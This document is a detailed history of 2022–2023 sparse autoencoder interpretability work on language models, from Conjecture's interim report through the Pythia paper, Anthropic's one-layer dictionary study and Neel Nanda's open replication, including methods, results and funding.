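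The researchers estimated from a labelled subset that about 600 features were easy to label and had one meaning each. The slides list 31 labels, described as a random sample. The researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and a seventh as perhaps dead. A few more cover apparently unrelated things, such as feature 620, for the word "parking" and the token "Im", or feature 677, for "rational" and terrorism. That leaves about 20 labels with one clear meaning, or roughly two thirds, which is in line with 600 out of a dictionary of about 1,000. But with a sample of 31, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

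A more serious weakness is that the labels had no baseline for comparison. People can often find a pattern in the examples that most strongly activate almost any direction, including a single neuron. Sharkey and colleagues knew this, and listed a comparison with neurons and random directions among their next steps. They also planned to try larger language models, automate the labelling, and switch features off or swap them to see how the model's behaviour changed. Until somebody ran these tests, the evidence that sparse autoencoders worked on language models consisted of similar-looking charts and a list of plausible labels from a model with 16 dimensions.

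Pierre Peigné, a researcher at the training programme SERI MATS, was already working on one of the planned improvements. He started the autoencoder from a sample of real activations instead of random numbers. Each activation should be a mix of only a few features, so the dictionary begins closer to the true features. The dictionary's MMCS was higher early in training, but it reached full recovery at about the same time as with a random start.

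### The dispute over publishing early

Shortly before the interim report appeared, Conjecture had decided to publish unfinished work. In November 2022 Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, reviewed the company's first eight months and concluded that its researchers had spent too long polishing. They thought, for example, that a paper on polytopes, another proposed unit for interpreting networks, could have been released sooner. They had wanted to impress funders and avoid embarrassment, and they now called this "a bad policy". The company planned to work in shorter cycles and publish more, including imperfect and "sometimes even stupid" work. They also argued that interpretability researchers had many small unpublished experiments that others would benefit from seeing.

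The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed strongly in a comment on the retrospective. He thought the field was full of questions that one person could make some progress on in a day. He added that organisations outside academia were well placed to publish such work, because academics who share partial results risk being beaten to the finished paper, which can damage their careers.

In June 2023 two anonymous critics judged most of Conjecture's public research to be of low quality, which they attributed partly to a young and inexperienced team. They thought the company's bar for publication was too low, which made useful results harder to pick out. They judged that even all of its research together would not have met the standard of a workshop paper. They criticized isolated observations without follow-up or tests in other settings, and posts that did not make clear how strong the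 evidence was. They recommended an internal review before publication. They also compared the output with the company's resources of about $10 million in investment and at least 22 staff.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece, but agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already admitted this in public. A researcher outside the company made a better defence, arguing that it was unfair to judge posts presented as preliminary by the standard of a conference paper. A group that tries many ideas in search of a few big successes will also have many failures, and he thought it should be judged partly on how it chooses and drops ideas. He added that he knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the sparse coding work. The critics replied that this was useful to know and counted in Conjecture's favour, but that a fair account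 had to include the failures too.

The critics had focused on work from before the change of policy, mainly the polytope paper and an essay on language models as simulators, and mentioned sparse autoencoders only in passing. Some of their complaints apply to the interim report. Its result on synthetic data was convincing but its result on a language model was not, and an internal reviewer might well have asked for longer training before the company released an estimate of 100,000 features. But the delay would also have held back the synthetic result, which was the part other researchers could use.

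Their complaint that nobody followed up Conjecture's observations fits this case badly. The same team had already published its update, and others were repeating the experiment. Early publication had made that possible, but not easy. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* explains that the original code was proprietary, so the replicators rebuilt the synthetic test and put their own version online for anyone to extend. By then Sharkey and several other interpretability researchers had left Conjecture, which had turned to a different research programme.

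<!-- Note for the editor: S2 and S3 are copies of the interim report, which the tool refused ("not to be used", not to be sought elsewhere). I took the refusal to cover the post itself, so this section does not use either copy; its account of the December experiments rests on the background explainer. Left out as a result: the link between best penalty and dictionary size, the report's own warning that extraction might cost more than training, Sharkey's later regrets about the L1 division and the feature estimate, and his reply on publishing policy. If the refusal does not cover these copies, those points can be added. -->

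## The open replications and the Pythia paper of September 2023

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, two grant-funded researchers, posted their replication of Conjecture's synthetic test in June 2023. They redrew three of its charts beside the originals: the recovery of true features, the number of dead features, and the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The replication contributed public code but no new findings. Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart worked with them over the summer, and Sharkey answered questions and commented on drafts. By the end of September the five had written a paper about language models that others had trained.

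### A second small transformer

*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* appeared about two weeks after the first post and repeated the work in Conjecture's April slides. The replicators trained a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of 32 dimensions, twice the width of Conjecture's, and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Training took about nine hours on four gaming graphics cards. The resulting language model was poor, with a perplexity of about 170, meaning that on average it was as unsure of the next token as if choosing among 170 equally likely ones.

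Conjecture had judged its dictionaries by their average similarity to larger ones. Cunningham and Riggs Smith looked at each feature's score and found two groups. Some features had a near-identical match in the larger dictionary. Others scored around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would score. Both groups grew with dictionary size, but the second grew faster.

The average similarity between dictionaries can fall even as the number of repeatable features rises. For example, if 150 of a dictionary's 200 entries have a close match in another dictionary, with a similarity of 0.95, and the other 50 have a similarity of only 0.3, the average is 0.79. A dictionary of 1,000 entries with 300 close matches and 700 poor ones, at the same similarities, averages only 0.50, although it contains twice as many repeatable features. So a falling average in Conjecture's charts did not necessarily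 mean that larger dictionaries were worse.

The replicators also explained the diagonal lines in Conjecture's charts of dictionary size against penalty. Conjecture had divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the pressure towards sparsity unless the researchers doubled the coefficient too. Without the division, one coefficient worked for a wide range of sizes, so finding good settings took much less effort.

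Other results were less encouraging. Longer training made the dictionaries agree more, but so slowly that undertraining might not fully explain why the larger ones failed to converge. The learned features were also spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction would be. Some accounts of how MLP layers compute predict that features will be concentrated on a few neurons. Many features looked interpretable from the examples that activated them most strongly, but the replicators wrote that they could not conclude anything until they had compared the features with neurons and other baselines. They asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for that comparison.

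### Features in a public model

In July, Riggs Smith applied the method to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from a family released by the open research group EleutherAI. He trained two dictionaries separately on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer and looked for features that appeared in both. The post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, contains a much more thorough study of a single feature than Conjecture's slides did.

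The feature responds to the dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Its strongest examples all fitted this description, but strong examples can mislead, so Riggs Smith also sampled weaker ones. One of the weakest was the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff", where the activation was 0.14, compared with about 5 for a formula. To test whether the feature distinguished mathematics from money, he put every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the text "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and the ones that lowered it most were related to money. When he removed the feature's direction from the layer, only the predictions for LaTeX tokens seemed to change, some for the better and some for the worse.

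He also checked whether the feature was just a single neuron, and found that it drew on between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on how he counted.

The total of 600 is much less well supported than the case study. It appears to rest mainly on the agreement between the two dictionaries, since Riggs Smith looked at only the 70 best-matched features, for about two minutes each. Most of the poorly matched features were dead. But after training on more data, he found meaningful features that only one dictionary contained, so matching is not a reliable test of whether a feature is real.

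*Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* soon followed and reported more than 3,000 features. The dictionary used for the examples had only about 2,000 entries, so the total must come from a larger dictionary or from several. Most features stood for single words, but some depended on context. One responded to German text, another to the question-and-answer format of the Stack Exchange websites, and a third to the first part of a surname. Removing a feature for title case cut the log-probability of "Of" by 4, which makes the word about 55 times less likely. The effects of removing features from the MLP layer had not always made sense.

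The most discussed example was a feature for the word after "and", which raised the chance of "alike" and "respectively". One reader was impressed because the model could not have got this feature from the current word alone. Another suggested that the feature might only record that the previous token was "and". Riggs Smith mostly agreed, but noted that removing the word before "and" sometimes mattered too. He had written the post quickly and still had no baselines.

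### Automated scoring

Cunningham supplied the baselines later in July with *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. He borrowed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published in May for describing neurons, in which one language model writes a description and another tries to use it. For each feature, the steps were:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the feature's activation on every token.
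2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activation and show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on ten new fragments, five from the top 20 and five chosen at random from those where the feature's activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the autointerpretability score.

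One feature in an MLP layer scored 0.38 with the description "the dollar sign symbol". It also responded to the pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored better. A low score can therefore result from a poor description of a clear feature.

In the MLP layer, the learned features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions, and directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. Cunningham also tested whether this advantage came from the autoencoder's negative offset, which silences weak, noisy activations. Adding a similar offset to neurons and random directions barely helped them. Without their offset, the learned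 features still had the best combined score, but their scores on random fragments alone fell to almost zero.

This first dictionary had 2,048 entries for 2,048 neurons, so it was not overcomplete. Its success suggested that neurons were the wrong directions to study, but it could not show that the layer held more features than neurons.

In the residual stream, the learned features scored no higher than the model's own dimensions. Cunningham traced this to scoring top and random fragments together. For example, a direction might alternate between 6 and 10 throughout the top fragments and stay near zero in the random ones. A description that leads to a prediction of 8 for every token in the top fragments and zero elsewhere would score about 0.94, although it explains none of the variation within a fragment. Some dimensions of the residual stream behaved roughly this way in passages full of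 numbers. When he scored top and random fragments separately, the learned features scored higher than the dimensions on both.

The explanation is convincing, but he found it after seeing a disappointing result, and only one dictionary was involved. The comparison needed repeating on more layers.

### The September paper

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of Pythia-70M and added experiments on Pythia-410M. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs Smith contributed equally, and the other co-authors were Huben and Sharkey. The peer-reviewed version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) has the same title but lists Huben first.

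Their autoencoder uses one matrix, M, both to compute the strengths c and to rebuild the activation, an arrangement known as tied weights:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The autoencoder uses the usual loss. The researchers tied the encoder and decoder weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Tying the weights also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. It did no harm in the residual stream but did some harm in the MLP layers.

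The formulas also imply that a negative offset weakens active features. Every row of M has length 1, so a feature active on its own with strength g comes out as g + b, and in practice the offset b was always negative. With an offset of −0.5, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 1.5, and a tied encoder cannot scale it back up. A more negative offset suppresses more interference but also weakens active features more.

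Each autoencoder trained on between 5 million and 50 million activations, far fewer than Bricken and colleagues used. One run took less than an hour on a single A40 data-centre graphics card. The dictionaries in the main comparison had 1,024 features for 512 dimensions, or about half a million weights, less than 1% of the model's size. After Conjecture's alarming first estimate, the Pythia experiments showed that a small dictionary could be useful, though not that it was complete.

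### How the features scored

The researchers scored 150 features per method at each layer of the residual stream. The learned features scored clearly higher than the baselines in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than any of the baselines.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either the autoencoders or the scoring may work less well in later layers, which would explain the decline. Late features are often easier to understand by the token they help to predict, but GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them. The researchers examined a late feature by hand and found it clear, which supports the scoring explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

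The advantage was also relative. These are the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

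Their average is about 0.31. Even the best description explains only about a third of the variation in its feature's activation, and that description covers two unrelated things.

Two checks made the comparison more credible. With random fragments only, all scores fell, but the learned features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions as the autoencoder closed only a small part of the gap. ICA was at a disadvantage because the available software was slow and the researchers fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations. In a comment on the paper's summary post, Cunningham said it was unclear whether more data would have helped much, because ICA cannot learn more directions than the activations have dimensions.

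The scores are weaker evidence for superposition, because dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones. A high score per feature therefore does not depend on the model having more features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately, so they explained more in total.

None of the baselines addressed a more basic objection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found readable features in models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the readability may therefore come from patterns in the text itself. A comparison with an untrained copy of Pythia would have shown how much.

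The samples were small because of the cost. In June, the replicators had estimated about 20 cents per query. EleutherAI later estimated that scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each, and offered a pipeline that could do it for $1,300 with an open model.

### Changing which name the model predicts

High scores don't show whether the model uses the features, and Yun and colleagues had left that question open in their study of BERT. To test this, the researchers used indirect object identification, a task that others had already studied. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob".

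They prepared a second version of each sentence with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob. They ran the model on the Vanessa version and saved the strength of every feature at one layer. Then they ran it on the Bob version and, for a chosen set of features, replaced the strengths with the saved ones:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here c̄ⱼ is the saved strength of feature j, cⱼ its strength in the Bob version, and fⱼ its direction. They wanted to know how many features they had to change before the model made the predictions it would have made after reading about Vanessa. They measured the remaining difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. They used an existing algorithm for finding circuits to rank the features by how much each helped, averaged over 50 examples.

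In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than PCA to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and the changes were smaller overall. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to explain the difference.

But the sparse dictionaries could not fully reach the target. Even if the researchers change every feature, the activation contains the reconstruction of the Vanessa version plus whatever the autoencoder failed to capture in the Bob version. PCA with all its components has no such leftover. A stronger sparsity penalty made the autoencoder's leftover larger.

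This was the paper's best evidence that the model uses the features, because the test measured the model's predictions and involved no judgement about what a feature means. But it covered only one simple task, and the researchers did not compare their features with neurons or ICA directions.

### An apostrophe and a closing bracket

The paper also examines a few individual features. One in the residual stream responds almost only to apostrophes, and its weaker activations fall on similar punctuation. Removing it lowers the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect, since "s" often follows an apostrophe in words like "let's". The dimension of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes is much less specific and also responds to other things at moderate strengths.

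The feature responds to only some apostrophes. Other features respond to those in "I'll" or "don't", and another to those in names like O'Brien. The researchers found the main feature by running a test sentence and looking for features that were active on its apostrophe. It was third on the resulting list, so it is an example of what the dictionary contains, but not a typical entry.

A feature in the last layer predicts a closing bracket. To find out what activates it, the researchers took 20 passages where its activation was at least half its maximum. They switched off each feature in the previous layer, one at a time, and recorded how much the bracket feature's activation fell. Repeating this for the most important features, layer by layer, gave a tree of causes. The earlier features responded to text that comes before a closing bracket, such as dates, acronyms and phrases inside brackets.

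The procedure could miss features that have the same effect, because if either of two features is enough to activate a third, removing only one has little effect. Riggs Smith had pointed out the same weakness in July when he was removing words from the text. The researchers also tried to trace connections directly from the model's weights, without running it on text, but found nothing meaningful.

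### What the autoencoders missed

In the summary post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the researchers say they did not find all the features.

Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Reconstructing even a single layer therefore lost information that was important to the model's predictions. In a preliminary test on GPT-2 small, an autoencoder also trained to preserve the model's predictions raised perplexity by only 2.6. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and texts differed, but the second suggests that part of the loss came from the training method.

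The researchers could not tell what caused the remaining error. Better training might remove it, or some of the model's information might not take the form of fixed directions. They also suggested that each extra thousand features might only halve the error, in which case no finite dictionary would be complete.

Dead features were a bigger problem in MLP layers than in the residual stream. Residual stream dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some features began to die, but in most MLP layers many died even with the sparsity penalty set to zero. If an MLP dictionary had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, leaving fewer working features than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive. The researchers planned to restart dead features during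 training but had not yet done so.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity increased. If a layer had a definite set of features, one might expect accuracy to drop sharply beyond some level of sparsity. They took the smooth trade-off as some evidence that no single decomposition is right, but warned that confirming this would take many more experiments. The result counts against the premise of Conjecture's three checks, that a layer has a true number of features to find.

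### Who paid for it

According to the summary post, the work took three main researchers four months. The largest identifiable source of money was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. It had been funding Riggs Smith for some time, at first for other work. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists two grants to him of $40,000 each, one in January 2022 to build language-model tools and one in September 2022 to study how training shapes a model's values. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 for research on hidden messages in model outputs.

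The fund's grants for sparse coding itself came in the third quarter of 2023, when the first replications were already public:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs Smith | $40,000 | Six months on sparse autoencoders |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,300 | Six months to continue and scale up the sparse coding project |
| Aidan Ewart | $7,700 | Six months of part-time interpretability research |

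These add up to $83,000, though part of that must have paid for work after the paper. Another estimate comes from pricing the labour. Three people working for four months is one year of work, which would cost $80,000 at Riggs Smith's rate, not counting Huben, Sharkey or the computing.

Cunningham did much of his share of the work as a fellow of SERI MATS, funded by the charity AI Safety Support. The Long-Term Future Fund had given the programme $316,000 in June 2022, a year before his cohort. Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, but its size is not public. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a total of $7,486,651 for individual career grants from 2022 to 2025 without naming recipients, so his grant may not be included.

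The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computers through EleutherAI, which also hosted the group's discussions. OpenAI donated the credits for automated scoring, so the replicators got most of what they had asked readers for in June. Neither contribution has a published value. The group chose its topic independently of the large laboratories, but its main measurement depended on OpenAI's models and donation.

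*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the fund's next report, ranked the combined work of independent researchers and Anthropic on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected that Anthropic's work, not the independent work, had settled whether the method was worth pursuing. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge. By then the fund had become stricter about interpretability grants, because it thought researchers in the field had less trouble finding money and jobs elsewhere. Cunningham had moved to Anthropic by May 2024, when he co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

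## Anthropic's one-layer experiment and how its method differed

Anthropic's interpretability team published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the Pythia paper. Cunningham's group had applied a low-compute autoencoder to every layer of a language model that other people had built. Bricken and colleagues instead trained their own one-layer transformer, the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand", and put most of their effort into the dictionary.

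Anthropic's researchers had first tried the other remedies for superposition that the team had proposed in 2022. Brian Chen ran the experiments in which neurons that fired alone were still polysemantic. He also devised the example of one neuron and four equally common features that never occur together. There, the loss is lower when the neuron mixes two features (about 0.7) than when it tracks only one (about 0.8).

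This depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. Under squared error, the two solutions have the same average error. A neuron that tracks one feature gives an error of zero a quarter of the time and 2/3 otherwise, which averages 1/2. A neuron that mixes two features gives an error of 1/2 every time. The autoencoder trains on squared error, so its hidden units don't have the same incentive to mix features. If they did, the dictionary might have mixed features too, which is the problem it was meant to solve. The example covers only the extreme case of one neuron firing at a time. For milder sparsity, the conclusion depends on experiments that the team describes only briefly.

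The team also tried several classical dictionary-learning methods, ran into overfitting, and settled on a sparse autoencoder similar to Conjecture's.

### The model and its dictionaries

The transformer had a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. A model this small needs far less, but they hoped that long training would produce cleaner features. They expected a small model to have fewer features to find. Its single layer made each feature's effect on the predictions almost linear, so they could calculate that effect from the weights. They trained a second transformer the same way from a different random start, to see whether the same features would appear.

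To train the dictionaries, they ran the model on 40 million passages, kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Each autoencoder trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activations, which came to just over 8 billion activations with no repeats. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features.

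That autoencoder has about 4.2 million weights. Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, estimates that the transformer has about 200,000 parameters outside its token embeddings. The autoencoder was therefore about 20 times the size of the network it examined, whereas a typical Pythia dictionary was less than 1% of the size of its model.

The researchers had no reliable measure of success. They tried scoring dictionaries by the total information needed to describe the data, but the scores did not track how readable the features were. They relied instead on reading features, counting how often each one fired, checking the reconstruction error and testing on toy data with known answers.

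### Reviving dead features

Features that stop firing receive no further training, so they waste space in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. For each dead feature, pick one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked.
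4. Point the feature's decoder direction at that activation. Point its encoder direction the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its offset to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's memory for the changed weights.

The revived feature starts where the dictionary reconstructs activations worst, and its short encoder vector makes it fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the other features less. Peigné had used a related idea when he started training from real activations instead of random numbers.

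Resampling worked better than leaving features dead or restarting them at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the researchers resampled too often. In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features were still dead at the end. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly, so the researchers left both groups out of their analysis. They concede that they did not test each part of their recipe separately.

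### Arabic script and base64

The team studied four features in detail: those for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). For each feature, they wrote a formula to estimate how strongly a piece of text belongs to the category, then compared that estimate with the feature's activation.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places.

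To test the feature's effect, the researchers held it at its highest observed value while giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10. The model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. Removing the feature from Arabic passages made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. These tests are strong evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, with no information about how the model uses them.

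No single neuron matches the Arabic script feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron in the layer and found Arabic script only once.

| Feature | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
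| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to a crude formula, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. The dictionary has a separate feature for those. The DNA formula was too strict. In nearly all the cases they printed where the formula and the feature disagreed, the formula had rejected text that was DNA, for example because it contained spaces.

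The researchers chose these features because they were easy to check. A feature for fantasy games, say, would have no such formula.

### How readable the other features were

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 randomly selected features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on a scale up to 14. Using the full range of activations matters because many polysemantic neurons look clear from their strongest examples alone. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The difference is too large to be due to chance, though a rater who knew the project so well may often have recognised the neurons.

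For a larger sample, the team had Claude 2 write a description of each feature from up to 49 examples, then predict the feature's activations on 60 new fragments of nine tokens each. The Pythia group had used a similar procedure but took half its test fragments from the feature's strongest activations, while Anthropic sampled both weak and strong ones. Features again scored higher than neurons. In another test, Claude used the description to predict whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

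The team then shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score for predicted activations than those from the trained one. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which makes them easy to describe. When the single-token features were excluded, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model's remaining features looked like polysemantic neurons. The shuffled model's features scored at chance on the test of which tokens come next.

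The Pythia paper lacked this control, so its activation scores alone are weak evidence that the model had learned the features.

Many features' scores also dropped to nearly zero when Bricken and colleagues reweighted the fragments to match how often they would occur in ordinary text. Most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so even a low rate of false alarms can far outnumber the correct predictions. The team treats this as a fault in the reweighted measure. That is fair for judging whether a description fits, but anyone using such descriptions to monitor a model would face the same false alarms.

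### How much of the layer the features explain

To measure what the dictionary missed, the team replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's loss rose by 21% of the amount it rose when they set the activations to zero, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

These percentages look better than they should, because a model that has learned to rely on a layer does unusually badly when that layer's output is removed. In informal experiments, the researchers found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. Recovered loss also does not measure how much of the layer is understood, because not every feature that contributes to it can be interpreted.

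### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries add new topics, and they also divide single features into several related ones. Bricken and colleagues call this division feature splitting. With 512 features, one feature covers all base64 text. With 4,096 there are three base64 features, and with 16,384 there are many more.

Of the three base64 features, one responds mainly to letters and another to single digits. The digit feature gives a lower probability to the next token being a digit than the letter feature does, because two digits in a row would normally have been merged into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another. The researchers couldn't explain the third feature until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that it responds to base64 that decodes to readable text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, so a probe, which tests for a property chosen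 in advance, would have missed it.

The team suspects that there is an ideal, very large set of features grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary returns a summary of each cluster. If so, finding the right dictionary size matters much less than Conjecture had assumed when it designed its three checks. The idea would also explain why Riggs Smith found so many single-word features in Pythia, since a small dictionary would merge the different contexts in which a word appears.

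Other cases are harder to accept as real. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The L1 penalty could produce these by itself. Suppose the model stores "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, each active with strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them, with a strength of √2, gives the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41. A dictionary with room for the combined entry will tend to learn it, even if the model stores the two properties separately.

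Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may push too far towards sparsity, but they think the combined features are at least partly real. A model with separate features can only add the predictions for "after the" to those for "in physics", while a combined feature allows sharper predictions. A model could therefore benefit from learning combined features, but Bricken and colleagues did not test whether theirs had learned them. In January 2024 the team wrote in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it kept finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features".

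Some later autoencoders use nested dictionaries to limit the problem. The first entries in these dictionaries have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which helps preserve broad features alongside narrow ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of such autoencoders built for Google's Gemma models.

### Agreement between two models

If dictionary learning finds something real, two models trained on the same text should produce similar features. For each feature in the main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in the second model's dictionary with the most similar activations over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 for features, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

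The comparison slightly favours features, because each had 4,096 candidates for its best match and each neuron only 512. The two models also had the same design and training text, and the team calls agreement between such models the most minimal version one could hope for. The result is still good evidence that the features don't depend on one model's random start.

Two features can fire together but have different output weights. The activations of one pair had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both predicted the full stop that follows. Their effects differed only on tokens that had almost no chance of coming next.

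Large autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts may share as few as 30% of their features, according to a later finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, cited in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). This is less reassuring about repeatability than the median of 0.72, but the two results do not conflict, because many features can lack a good match even when the median is 0.72.

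### The two methods side by side

Huben compared the methods in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, three days after Anthropic's paper came out. The table follows his comparison, with details added or corrected from the two papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Model studied | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | Their own one-layer model, about 13 million parameters |
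| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Separate |
| Offsets | Encoder only | Encoder, plus one subtracted from the input and added back to the output |
| Training data | 5 million to 50 million activations, sometimes repeated | 8 billion activations, no repeats |
| Dead features | Left dead | Resampled four times |
| Models used for scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
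| Tests the other paper lacks | PCA, ICA and random directions; swapping names; tracing causes across layers | Blind human ratings; shuffled weights; a second model; share of loss recovered |

Huben gave his own team's training data as 10 million tokens, which would make Anthropic's 800 times as large. Anthropic's data was 160 times as large as that of the largest Pythia runs, which used 50 million activations, and 1,600 times as large as that of the smallest. Repeated passes narrow the gap somewhat, since three passes over 50 million activations make 150 million training examples, about 1/53 of Anthropic's total, but they contain no new text.

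The extra data matters most for rare features. A feature that fires on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in Anthropic's data and at most 50 times in the Pythia group's. Bricken and colleagues judged subjectively that more data made features "sharper".

Anthropic learned an MLP dictionary with far more live features than neurons, which the Pythia group had struggled to do. The two papers don't show which change was responsible, because Anthropic used different data, separate weights, resampling and a different model all at once. Cunningham and colleagues had already noticed that separate weights kept more MLP features alive, so the data was probably not the whole explanation.

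The Pythia paper studied models with many layers and traced how features in one layer activate features in the next, which is impossible in a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues cited this work as a reason to think their own results would generalise. In their one-layer model, they could follow connections between features only through the text itself. For example, one feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. Another fires on the underscore and makes more capitals likely, and together they help the model write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

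The Pythia group also compared its features with those of other methods, while Anthropic mainly compared its features with neurons. Neurons are often polysemantic, which makes them easy to beat, and Anthropic's ratings don't show whether a simpler method such as ICA would have done nearly as well on its model.

### Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who did not work there, to comment on the paper, and he repeated the core experiment. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on 2 billion tokens from a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card. Nanda released the code and two trained autoencoders, so others could study the method on an MLP layer without Anthropic's model or budget.

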